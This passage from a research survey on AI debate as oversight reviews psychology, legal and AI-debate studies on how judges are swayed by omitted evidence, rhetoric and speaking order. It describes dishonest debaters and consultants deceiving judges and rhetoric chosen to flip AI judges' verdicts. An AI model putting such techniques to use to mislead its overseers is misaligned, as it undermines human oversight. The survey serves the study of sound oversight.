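A single weak argument can count against the side that makes it. Brown University (2011) describes experiments by Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow, who found that people sometimes consider a prediction less likely after reading weak evidence for it than after reading none. One example concerns a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid or electric car. The credit cannot make people less likely to buy such cars, and reading about it doesn't remove the other reasons they might have. In a debate, though, this reaction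 might be reasonable, because a debater who offers only a weak argument probably has nothing better. If judges react this way, a debater does better to leave out a true but weak argument, and the judge then sees a pool of arguments that looks stronger than it is.

Hidden-profile experiments show that a group can make a poor choice even when nobody wants to hide anything. In the first, published by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, groups of students chose among candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, most groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of the best candidate's merits. The members could have pooled what they knew to get the full picture, but they mostly talked about facts they all already knew and chose a worse candidate.

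Simple probability explains part of this. Suppose a group of four compares candidate A, who has eight merits, with candidate B, who has four. Every member knows all of B's merits but only two of A's, and no two members know the same merit of A's. If each person who knows a merit has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a merit that all four know has a 76% chance of being mentioned (1 − 0.7⁴), and a merit that only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, the group will hear about three of B's merits (4 × 0.76) and 2.4 of A's (8 × 0.3). The group therefore hears more in favour of B, whom every member already preferred, although A has twice as many merits.

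In most AI debate experiments, both debaters can read all the material, and one of them always has a reason to bring up A's neglected merits, but the hidden-profile groups had no such advocate. The problem is more likely to arise in recursive oversight if different people judge different parts of a large argument and then have to combine what they learned.

### What reduces the error

Researchers have tried several inexpensive ways of reminding people about missing evidence.

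| What the researchers added | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students rated the likely strength of the unseen side before estimating the votes | Brenner and colleagues | The gap between readers of opposite sides fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7 |
| A one-line hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers | Enke | Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 |
| Six earlier tasks with feedback on the correct answers | Enke | No reduction |
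| A look at two other participants' estimates | Enke | Most people kept their own estimates |
| A cue about the set of funds behind an advertisement | Koehler and Mercer | It countered the neglect, though people's statistical reasoning also mattered |

The simplest remedy in the table, asking people one question about the side they had not seen, was also one of the most effective. Brenner and colleagues had 149 students read one side of two cases, and half of them first answered whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger. On average, they expected the unseen side to be only slightly weaker. The students had apparently been failing to think about the other side more than underrating it. Brenner and colleagues suggest that writing out the other side's arguments might help further. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had already used a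 similar exercise, in which people listed reasons for and against both possible answers to a question before choosing one and stating their confidence.

Exercises like these depend on whether the judge can imagine what is missing. That was easy in the union representative's case. It would be much harder in a debate about whether a large program is secure, where the judge needs the debaters because they know things the judge doesn't.

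The evidence on feedback is mixed. Jin and colleagues found that people were too trusting only when they got no repeated feedback, but feedback on six tasks did not help Enke's participants. Enke's participants may have needed more feedback, or it may be easier to learn that a particular kind of person hides bad news than to work out why an estimate was wrong. Developers could give judges feedback only on questions with known answers, and would have to hope that judges applied what they learned to other questions.

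Judges can also be too sceptical. In the earlier example with ten weighted arguments, showing each side's best two gave the true answer a lead of 7 to 6. A cautious judge might assume that each side had two more arguments, each as strong as the weaker one it had shown. This would add 4 to the true side and 6 to the false side, so the judge would choose the false answer by 12 to 11. The true side actually had four more arguments and the false side had two. To correct for selection, a judge needs some idea of how much each side left out, not just a general suspicion of debaters.

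### A test for debate judges

Experimenters could adapt Enke's scale to measure selection neglect in debates:

1. Collect a large pool of arguments on a question, for example by running many debates about the same story.
2. Ask one group of human judges to read the whole pool. Call the average probability they give to one of the answers F.
3. Show a second group a short selection that favours this answer, and ask them to suppose that nothing else could be said on the question. Call their average N.
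4. Show a third group the same selection and explain how the debaters chose it. Call their average S.

The degree of neglect is (S − F)/(N − F). If F is 60%, N is 90% and S is 84%, the degree of neglect is 0.8, which would mean the judges made only a fifth of the correction they should have.

Running the test on both consultancies and debates would show whether judges allow for missing arguments themselves or depend on the opponent to supply them, which accuracy figures alone cannot show. If neglect is close to 0 in both, judges are allowing for what they have not been shown, and the case that selection decides the verdict is much weaker. If neglect is close to 1 but N and F are far apart only in consultancies, judges are as naive as Enke's participants, and the opponent is what keeps selection from misleading them in debates. If N and F are also far apart in debates, selection is misleading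 judges despite the opponent.

The test should include technical questions as well as stories, because judges who struggle to follow the arguments they are shown will probably think least about the missing ones. Half the judges in each group could first rate the strength of the arguments that neither side made. This would show whether Brenner and colleagues' remedy still works when the missing arguments are hard to imagine.

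## Does the verdict change when the facts stay the same but the order or wording differs?

A judge who saw every argument in the pool would still read them in a particular order and wording. If either can change the verdict, debaters keep some influence over it even when no argument is missing.

In principle, the order of independent arguments shouldn't matter, because their log-odds add together. But psychologists have found many order effects, which are changes in judgement caused only by the order in which people receive the same material.

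### First or last

In psychology, a primacy effect is an advantage for the side heard first, and a recency effect is an advantage for the side heard last. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale began studying both after the Second World War. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither.

Miller and Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, showed that timing explains part of the disagreement. They edited the transcript of a damages lawsuit to put all the plaintiff's material in one block and all the defendant's in another. They then varied which block came first, the delay between blocks, and when people gave their opinions.

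| Gap between the two sides | When people gave their opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Immediately | No clear order effect |
| None | A week later | The first side had the advantage |
| A week | Immediately after the second side | The last side had the advantage |
| A week | A week after the second side | No clear order effect |

Miller and Campbell also tested what people remembered, and this did not account for the changes in opinion. So forgetting does not seem to be the explanation for the third row, even though people have lost much of the first side's case by the time they hear the second.

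A judge in an AI debate usually reads both sides in one sitting and decides right away, as in the first row, so on this evidence the order should make little difference. Recursive oversight of a large project might be more like the third row if people judged different parts of the project weeks apart.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed a model that predicts when each effect will occur. People start from their current belief, the anchor, and adjust it as each new piece of evidence arrives. Let S be the current belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and let s be the strength of the new evidence, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). If the evidence supports the claim,

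new belief = S + β(1 − S)s.

If it counts against the claim, s is negative and

new belief = S + αSs.

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to evidence against the claim and for it, respectively. The size of the adjustment depends on the anchor. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same piece of contrary evidence has a greater impact when the anchor is larger.

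Suppose a judge at first thinks there is a 50% chance that a suspect is guilty, α and β are both 1, and the two sides have equally strong cases, 0.6 for guilt and −0.6 against.

- If the prosecution goes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The defence then lowers it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.
- If the defence goes first, the belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The prosecution then raises it to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

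The judge acquits in the first case and convicts in the second, although the evidence is identical. The two final beliefs differ by 36 percentage points. This gap always equals αβ times the product of the two strengths, whatever the judge believed at the start, so order has the most effect when both sides have strong cases. Similarly, Brenner and colleagues found that one-sided evidence misled people most when both sides were strong and evenly matched.

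In the model, order makes no difference when both pieces of evidence point the same way, because each piece closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to certainty and the fractions can be multiplied in any order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors, who revise their beliefs about a company's accounts as they examine the evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that support the model's prediction for conflicting evidence. People gave more weight to the latest evidence, and the effect was larger when the conflicting pieces were further apart in value. The effect remained even after training meant to help people understand the task.

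Adding rounds does not solve the problem in this model. If the two sides in the example keep alternating with arguments of the same strength, the judge's belief soon settles into a swing between 29% and 71%, and whoever speaks last wins. The swing comes from how the judge updates, unlike in the stairway lamp example, where the judge combined the evidence correctly and the question itself produced the same pattern.

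These formulas apply when people revise their opinion after every piece of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn expected a different result when people give a single opinion at the end. With short, simple material, people tend to anchor on the first piece and make one adjustment for everything that follows, which favours the first side. The same debate could therefore favour either side, depending on when the judge is asked for an opinion. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested asking the judge for an opinion after every statement to check whether it kept reversing. On the belief-adjustment model, asking so often could itself produce some of the reversals.

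### Jurors who lean early

In the belief-adjustment model, each piece of evidence has a fixed strength. Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo tested whether people also reinterpret the evidence to suit the side they already favour, a bias called predecisional distortion. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* notes that the bias was already known to sway consumer and management decisions.

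The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes the experiments. In the first, 126 students read a mock civil case and 122 read a mock criminal case. In the second, Carlson and Russo recruited 148 prospective jurors from a Wisconsin courthouse. Everyone first watched the state's 20-minute video for jurors, which warned them against hasty conclusions. They then read the background, opening arguments and witness statements. After each piece of evidence, they marked which party it favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that this verdict would win.

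Some distortion towards the leading verdict appeared in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors, and it was about twice as large among the jurors. It also increased with people's confidence in that verdict. Carlson and Russo thought the jurors had arrived with firmer beliefs and so became confident earlier.

A small example shows how this favours the side that leads first. Suppose one piece of evidence favours the plaintiff by one point, another favours the defendant by one point and three are neutral. Weighed fairly, the evidence is tied. But suppose a juror shifts every new piece by half a point towards the current leader. If the plaintiff's piece comes first, the juror counts each neutral piece as half a point for the plaintiff and the defendant's piece as only half a point for the defendant, so the plaintiff wins by two points. The result is reversed if the defendant's piece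 comes first.

Carlson and Russo advised jurors to put off any overall judgement for as long as possible, and cited unpublished evidence that people can avoid or greatly reduce the distortion once they know about it. Their method may have encouraged the bias, because people who must keep naming a leader may lean towards that side more than they otherwise would. Asking debate judges for running opinions carries the same risk. The distortion would strengthen the first side's advantage, whereas belief adjustment strengthens the last side's. Experiments with actual debates are needed to settle which effect is larger.

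### Four detective stories and 68 debates

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how human judges of AI debates respond to wording and order. They chose four short detective stories with known solutions and no serious crimes. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had most often thought guilty. Each debater gave one speech in each of three stages, first recounting the facts, then arguing for the accusation, and finally rebutting the other debater. The debaters could interpret the story's facts differently but could not invent any.

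Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions, which makes 68 debates in all. The alterations used four kinds of rhetoric:

- longer speeches
- technical-sounding language
- faulty reasoning
- arguments built around facts from the opening speech

Liu and colleagues applied each kind of change to the culprit's accuser in some versions and to the other debater in others, with two variants of each. They rewrote only the altered side's arguments and rebuttals and left the opponent's speeches unchanged.

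They recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. Each person read one debate without seeing the story, chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit, and earned an extra 50 cents for being right. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the verdicts when it used the rhetoric and 49.7% when its opponent did. Half of this 17.2-point difference is the 8.6-point shift mentioned earlier (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

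| Rhetoric | Estimated shift towards the side using it |
|---|---|
| Longer speeches | 11.1 points |
| Arguments built around the opening facts | 9.2 points |
| Technical-sounding language | 7.2 points |
| Faulty reasoning | 7.1 points |

No single kind of change had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged each. The estimates are too close together and too uncertain to rank. The largest estimate doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because the longer speeches included another supporting reason.

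The first speaker won 70.8% of the verdicts in the plain debates, slightly more than when it used the rhetoric. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the true figure could easily be ten points lower or higher, and the result is weak evidence that rhetoric helped only the second speaker.

Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. First, Liu and colleagues tried each altered debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. The human judges therefore saw rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, much as they would after best-of-N sampling. Second, the opponent's rebuttal was written for the plain version of the argument, so it could not point out a fallacy or object to unnecessary jargon. The study shows that rhetoric sways human judges when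 it goes unanswered, but not how much of that effect a good opponent could undo. However, nobody had trained the debaters to exploit judges or adapted the rhetoric to individual people, and either could make the effect larger.

People were poor at noticing the rhetoric. In altered debates, 55% said they had noticed some bias, but so did 49% of those who read plain ones. Only 30% correctly named the side using the rhetoric. These people chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, which suggests that recognising rhetoric helps people resist it. But they were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had rejected it. Their verdicts on the culprit were also no more accurate (52% against 51%), because the rhetoric was on the true side half of the time, so resisting it did not necessarily lead to the right answer.

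Even judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half of the time. Judges whose written explanations relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although the difference may partly reflect which story they read.

### The first speaker's advantage

Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect than rhetoric. The human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Judges chose the side using rhetoric 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

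In two of the stories the culprit's accuser always spoke first, and in the other two always second, so these figures compare two pairs of stories rather than the same debates in both orders. If the culprits in the first pair were easier to recognise, the results would look like an order effect. There are only six ways to choose two stories out of four, so even the most lopsided arrangement would come up by chance one time in six. The paper's small p-values do not allow for this, because the analysis counts each judge as a separate test of speaking order. Liu and colleagues also did not register a hypothesis about order before the study.

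The verdicts of the six AI models used for screening provide a rough check. Liu and colleagues published them for all 68 debates but did not analyse how human and AI judges differed.

| Judges | Correct when the true side spoke first | Correct when it spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| 369 people, one debate each | 63% | 41% |
| Six AI models, all 68 debates | 43% | 63% |

The AI judges did better on the stories that people found harder. If the first two stories had been easier for everyone, the models should have done better on them too. People may therefore favour the first speaker and these models the second, or people and models may find different stories difficult. Showing human judges the same opening speeches in both orders would help show which explanation is right.

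If the human effect is real, it fits both predecisional distortion and the version of the belief-adjustment model in which people give one opinion at the end. It fits less well with Miller and Campbell's results for people who heard both sides together and decided immediately. The format may also have helped the first speaker, who gave the first account of the case to someone who knew nothing about it. The second speaker offered no rebuttal until the last speech.

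The same study comes close to measuring a flip rate for human judges, because each story had 17 transcripts. But an average of fewer than five people judged each altered transcript. Even if a transcript would persuade half of all readers, a panel of five would split 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time, so comparing majority verdicts from panels this small would mostly measure chance. Measuring the flip rate properly would take dozens of judges per transcript, and preferably transcripts that differ in their arguments as well as their style.

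Across the 64 altered debates, the six AI models gave a different verdict than they had on the plain version in 97 of 384 cases, or about a quarter. The screening had guaranteed at least 64 of these changes, so the figure is weak evidence of how often rhetoric not selected for its effect would change a verdict. In one transcript, giving the innocent suspect's accuser technical-sounding language changed the verdicts of five of the six models.

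### AI judges and the last word

An earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer advantage for the second speaker with an AI judge. It used 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Four AI models debated each other in every pairing, with three turns of about 200 words each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. In the sequential debates, where the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. The exception was the most one-sided pairing, in which OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 76% of debates.

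The second speaker's advantage comes partly from having more opportunities to reply, so it is not purely an order effect. Carro and colleagues could not reverse the speeches after a sequential debate because the replies would not have made sense. Simultaneous debates didn't have this problem, so they showed the judge each exchange in both orders and averaged the results.

The experiment also gives some idea of the flip rate, because the judge ruled on every question several times with different debaters. On average, the judge chose its more frequent answer to a question in 85.9% of sequential debates, 84.5% of simultaneous debates and 77.7% of consultancies. Two randomly chosen sequential debates on the same question would therefore produce different verdicts at most 26% of the time, and two consultancies at most 40%. The judge's existing views probably explain much of the agreement, as Carro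 and colleagues suggest.

### AI models as judges in legal disputes

The most systematic test of argument order with AI judges, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. At least one of the original judges had dissented in every case, so competent lawyers could disagree about the right answer. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, split evenly across the cases and the two sides. AI judges then read the facts and one argument from each side. There were 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

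In a follow-up, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in every pair where GPT-4o had faced GPT-5.1. Neither argument replied to the other, so they made as much sense in either order. The reversal changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured one position, three the first party and five the second, so designers cannot assume that AI judges always favour whoever comes last.

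Some of these changes may be random. Suttle and Lillis also asked each AI judge to decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments, and recorded how often it gave its usual answer. A judge that gives its usual answer 89% of the time will give different answers in 11% to 20% of pairs of runs, depending on how its unusual answers are spread across the cases. The last column below shows this calculation for six of the set-ups.

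| AI judge | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Usual answer without arguments | Expected disagreement between two such runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 11% | 89% | 11–20% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 89% | 11–20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 97% | 3–6% |
| Mistral Small | 35% | 88% | 12–21% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 71% | 29–41% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 72% | 28–40% |

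Order clearly affected the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Small and GPT-5-nano. For the other three, reversing the order changed no more verdicts than rerunning the judge might have changed. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the effect of order exceeds ordinary instability in almost all cases, but they compare the share of changed verdicts with the share of unusual answers, and the second figure understates how often two runs would differ. Repeating each prompt in its original order, with the arguments included, would be a better control.

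GPT-5-nano also shows why the flip rate and the direction of an effect need separate measurements. It chose the first party 51% of the time, so it had almost no average preference for either position. Yet in 58% of the pairs, it chose the same position both times when the parties swapped places, so its verdict flipped. Sometimes it chose the first position and sometimes the second, so an experimenter who checked only the average would have missed these flips.

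### How much depends on the advocate

Suttle and Lillis also measured how much the verdict depended on which model wrote the argument. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if only the merits of a case counted, each advocate should have won about half of its contests. Depending on the AI judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average. When the judge's favourite advocate faced the weakest, the favourite won between 63% and 91% of the time.

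A low figure didn't always mean that the judge was relying on its own analysis. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning seemed among the hardest to sway when it was given both sides, but it changed its answer 82% of the time when it was given only an argument against its initial conclusion. Suttle and Lillis think the smallest models often cannot tell which of two competing arguments is better, so their verdicts are closer to random. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less than a fifth of the time in the same one-sided test, which suggests that it was relying on its own analysis.

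A better advocate might win by finding better points or by presenting the same points more persuasively. To separate these, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had made. If stronger advocates won mainly because they found points the others missed, sharing those points should have removed most of their advantage. The advantage shrank with 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but never significantly. In another test, the same model argued against itself, with the summary on one side only. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually narrowly, with 51% to 68% of the verdicts. The content of the arguments therefore made some difference, but much of the stronger advocates' advantage seems to come from how they select, arrange and express their points. The test cannot isolate the effect of wording, because advocates had 300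 words and still had to choose which of the lawyers' arguments to use.

The AI judges' preferences only partly matched those of human experts. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. Debaters trained against an AI judge could therefore learn to write in ways that would not persuade a person, and results from experiments with AI judges may be wrong about which kinds of wording would sway human judges.

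## Does an opposing debater supply what a single adviser leaves out?

Most debate experiments report only the verdict, which depends on whether the opponent finds and presents the missing argument and whether the judge uses it. In the 1970s, psychologists studying trials examined some of these steps separately.

### One presenter or two

Defenders of the adversary system, in which each side presents its own case in court, have long argued that it keeps a judge from deciding too early. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this in a 1972 experiment, which the legal scholar Damaska describes in detail in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. College students heard fifty short statements of fact and judged whether a man had used more force in a tavern brawl than self-defence allowed. Half the statements suggested that he had, and half that he had not. For some students, one person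 read all fifty. For the others, a "prosecutor" read the damaging statements and a "defence counsel" read the favourable ones.

The researchers first led half of the students to expect guilt by reading them similar cases in which the defendant had usually broken the law. These students convicted more often when one person presented everything than when two people did. Among the other students, the number of presenters made no significant difference. Diamond and Zeisel suggested in *Book Review* (1977) that this happened because listeners discount what an obvious partisan tells them but assume that a lone presenter is balanced.

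Damaska pointed out that both groups heard the same fifty statements, so nothing was left out. The case also had no independently correct answer, so the students who convicted as they had expected to may have been right. As a better test, Damaska proposed that researchers film a staged crime, list every fact visible in the film, and have people who had watched it testify at mock trials. The researchers could then check a judge's findings against what had happened. AI researchers later used science-fiction stories in much the same way.

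### How hard advocates search

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, did let advocates select the facts. In their study, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a similar case. Each student had five chances to buy facts, at a price that rose with every purchase, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Partisan students expected to earn more if their client won, while neutral students were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers set the share of facts favouring the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

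| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by partisan students | Facts bought by neutral students |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Having a client to defend made students search harder only when the early evidence went against them.

The researchers then paired the students to see what a judge would receive from both sides together.

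| Facts found, for and against side A | Two partisans presented | Two neutral students presented | A partisan for A and a neutral opponent presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| 25–75 | 36–64 | 25–75 | 33–67 |

Two opposing partisans turned 25–75 into 36–64 because the one with the weaker case bought more facts. It bought 27.5 on average, about seven of them favourable, while the one with the stronger case bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. Each side gave the judge little besides its favourable facts, so the judge received about seven facts for the weaker case and 13 for the stronger one, or roughly 35–65. If both sides had bought the same number, the mix would have stayed at 25–75.

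Lind and colleagues saw this as useful protection against an unlucky early sample of the evidence, but acknowledged that it makes a weak case look stronger than it should when the early sample was representative. In an AI debate, the false answer will usually have less evidence behind it, so its debater has more reason to keep looking. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) reach a similar result in a formal model where each side offers the court an interpretation of the evidence. If the court cannot tell perfectly which interpretation is likelier, its decisions are biased towards the less likely and more extreme one. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare a decision based on each side's most favourable evidence with one based on a neutral investigator's average, and find that neither is always better.

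In the last column of the table, a neutral opponent had access to the same facts as the partisan and reported them fairly, but the judge still received a slanted selection. An honest debater therefore has to concentrate on what the other side leaves out, since describing the evidence evenly is not enough.

Opposition did not increase the amount of evidence either. The judge received between 18 and 20 different facts on average under every arrangement, with no reliable differences. Diamond and Zeisel added that each student had only one case. A busy lawyer with many cases might respond to bad early evidence by settling that case and working on a more promising one.

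Partisans disclosed slightly more damaging facts when they expected a partisan opponent. On a scale where 0 means passing on the same mix of facts as they found and 1 means passing on only favourable ones, they averaged 0.85 against a partisan and 0.95 against a neutral opponent. Diamond and Zeisel thought the partisans might be admitting facts that the other side would have revealed anyway, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record. If so, expecting a partisan opponent brings out some of the missing evidence before the opponent speaks. Lind and colleagues had a less encouraging explanation, that highly motivated advocates mistook some damaging facts for helpful ones. *The Adversarial Bias*, a 2025 review article, argues that playing an adversarial role shifts people's own view of the evidence towards their side, which makes this explanation more plausible.

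### What the opponent knows

An opponent can reveal an omission only if it has some idea of what is missing. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Block and colleagues varied whether the opponent had such a clue. The party who deserved to lose knew a fact that damaged its own case. When the opponent knew nothing about that fact, a referee who investigated the case uncovered more and decided more accurately than one who listened passively to both parties, but when the opponent had a clue, the passive referee did better on both measures.

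Most AI debate experiments resemble the version with the clue, or go further, because both debaters can read the whole text. Developers could preserve this condition by giving two copies of one model the same documents. The condition would fail if one debater had private information, such as the results of its own experiment.

An opponent who doesn't know what was left out can still ask questions, but this doesn't necessarily help the judge. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a dispute in which the parties cannot lie but can withhold evidence, and each can question the other's testimony to suggest that something is missing. For example, suppose 100 plaintiffs present equally good evidence, but 30 of them have withheld something that would reverse the case. A judge who believes them all makes 30 mistakes. The defendants' lawyers choose questions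 that make 25 of these 30 stumble, along with 25 of the 70 who withheld nothing. A plaintiff who stumbles is equally likely to be in either group, which is just enough for the judge to find against them. The judge wrongly rejects 25 plaintiffs and wrongly believes five, so the total is still 30 mistakes.

In the full model, the outcome is worse than without questioning, because plaintiffs who expect such treatment invest less in gathering evidence. The remedy is to let the plaintiff's own lawyer ask follow-up questions. Suppose this restores the credibility of ten honest plaintiffs and five dishonest ones. The judge then wrongly rejects 15 honest plaintiffs and wrongly believes ten dishonest ones, making 25 mistakes. Questioning still discourages plaintiffs somewhat from gathering evidence, so whether it improves decisions overall depends on which effect is larger.

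### Debates about a hidden story

In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues reported the first major experiments on AI debate with human judges. People wrote arguments for opposing answers to difficult reading-comprehension questions, and judges could also look at the story for 90 seconds. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, whether they had one turn or a second turn for refutation.

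In 2023, Michael and colleagues got a better result with questions from the same collection, but their judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of a university debate team. All the judges in the table were human. The AI debaters and consultants were GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round |
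|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between humans | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters |
| Debate between AIs | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters |
| AI consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters |

With human debaters, adding an opponent raised judges' accuracy by ten percentage points. Judges read less of the story in debates (3.5% on average) than in consultancies (5.8%), so the gain did not come from seeing more of it. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent could have refuted it but didn't, whereas a lone consultant must support every claim with quotations.

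How often consultants deceived the judges shows how much the judges needed an opponent. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, the judges believed them 40% of the time. The judges' overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%, which implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer. GPT-4 deceived the judges less often. They were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% where it defended the correct one, so an opponent had little deception to expose.

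The advantage for human debate was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the experiment was not tightly controlled. The researchers introduced consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over time. The test also treats every session as independent, although the same people took part in many sessions.

### Missing evidence in the wrong verdicts

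Michael and colleagues also classified the causes of each wrong verdict in the sessions between humans. Their percentages correspond to 25 wrong verdicts in consultancies and 24 in debates. A verdict could have several causes, and the table gives counts for the most common ones.

| Reason for the human judge's error | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 13 | not applicable |
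| The honest side failed to present important evidence | 5 | 11 |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 5 | 9 |
| The dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 6 | 7 |
| The judge stopped after one round | 2 | 6 |
| The debaters did not respond to each other | 0 | 5 |

In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never saw key evidence because the consultant was hiding it. These cases made up 13 of all 96 consultancies, or 14%. That share rises to 19% if we include cases where an honest consultant failed to present important evidence. In debates, missing evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in 11 of 154 sessions, or 7%. An opponent thus seems to prevent many, but not all, of the errors caused by omissions.

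In nine debates, the honest debater presented a clear argument and the judge missed it. A better debater might help by repeating the point or explaining it more simply, but the judge's attention limits what any opponent can achieve.

These figures don't measure how often an opponent supplied the decisive quotation, because the researchers looked for causes only when the verdict was wrong. A judge can reach the right answer without seeing the best evidence, perhaps because a consultant seems evasive. If this happened more often in consultancies than in debates, the figures would understate how much an opponent changes what the judge sees.

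### Why the results differed

Michael and colleagues point to three differences between their study and the earlier one by Parrish and colleagues. Their debates continued until the judge chose to stop, so a debater always had to expect another reply, whereas a debater in the earlier format could make a false claim in the final turn without fear of refutation. Their judges could also ask questions. Finally, the earlier judges could skim the story themselves, so they may have paid little attention to the debaters.

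The studies changed all of these features at once, so we can't tell from them which one mattered most. They also tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped a judge who already had some access to the evidence, while Michael and colleagues compared two ways of giving evidence to a judge who had none, so a debater could supply far more in their experiment. Khan and colleagues later found an advantage for debate in a similar hidden-text setting.

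### AI judges with and without hidden information

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the advantage depended on hidden text. They used several AI models as judges and 128 questions from each of nine sets. In some sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material but was generally less capable than the debaters.

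Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. AI judges who could not see the article also did better with debate than alone, but giving them the article helped more. When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate helped slightly or not at all.

The opponent therefore seems to have helped in these experiments mainly by presenting evidence that the judge could not otherwise see. When both debaters and the judge have the same material, an opponent can still help by pointing out a flaw in the reasoning, but a weak judge may be unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that developers had trained the models mainly to answer questions directly, which would make judging a debate unfamiliar. Stronger debaters raised the AI judges' accuracy, but by less than in earlier research.

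### When a critic helps

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at tasks with nothing hidden. A strong AI model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the solution was correct, and the researchers checked its decision against held-out tests or the known answer. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

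A program may work on thousands of inputs and fail on one. The proposer can truthfully show the judge examples that work without mentioning the input that fails. The judge could in principle try that input without help, but might never think of it. In this experiment, the information missing from the proposer's case is often which input to check, and a good critic supplies it.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 43%, because it never rejects an incorrect solution. The table shows how this score changed when the researchers added a critic. It also shows the share of the correct verdicts they reviewed in which the AI judge had worked through the problem itself.

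| Proposer and critic | AI judge | Task | Change with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
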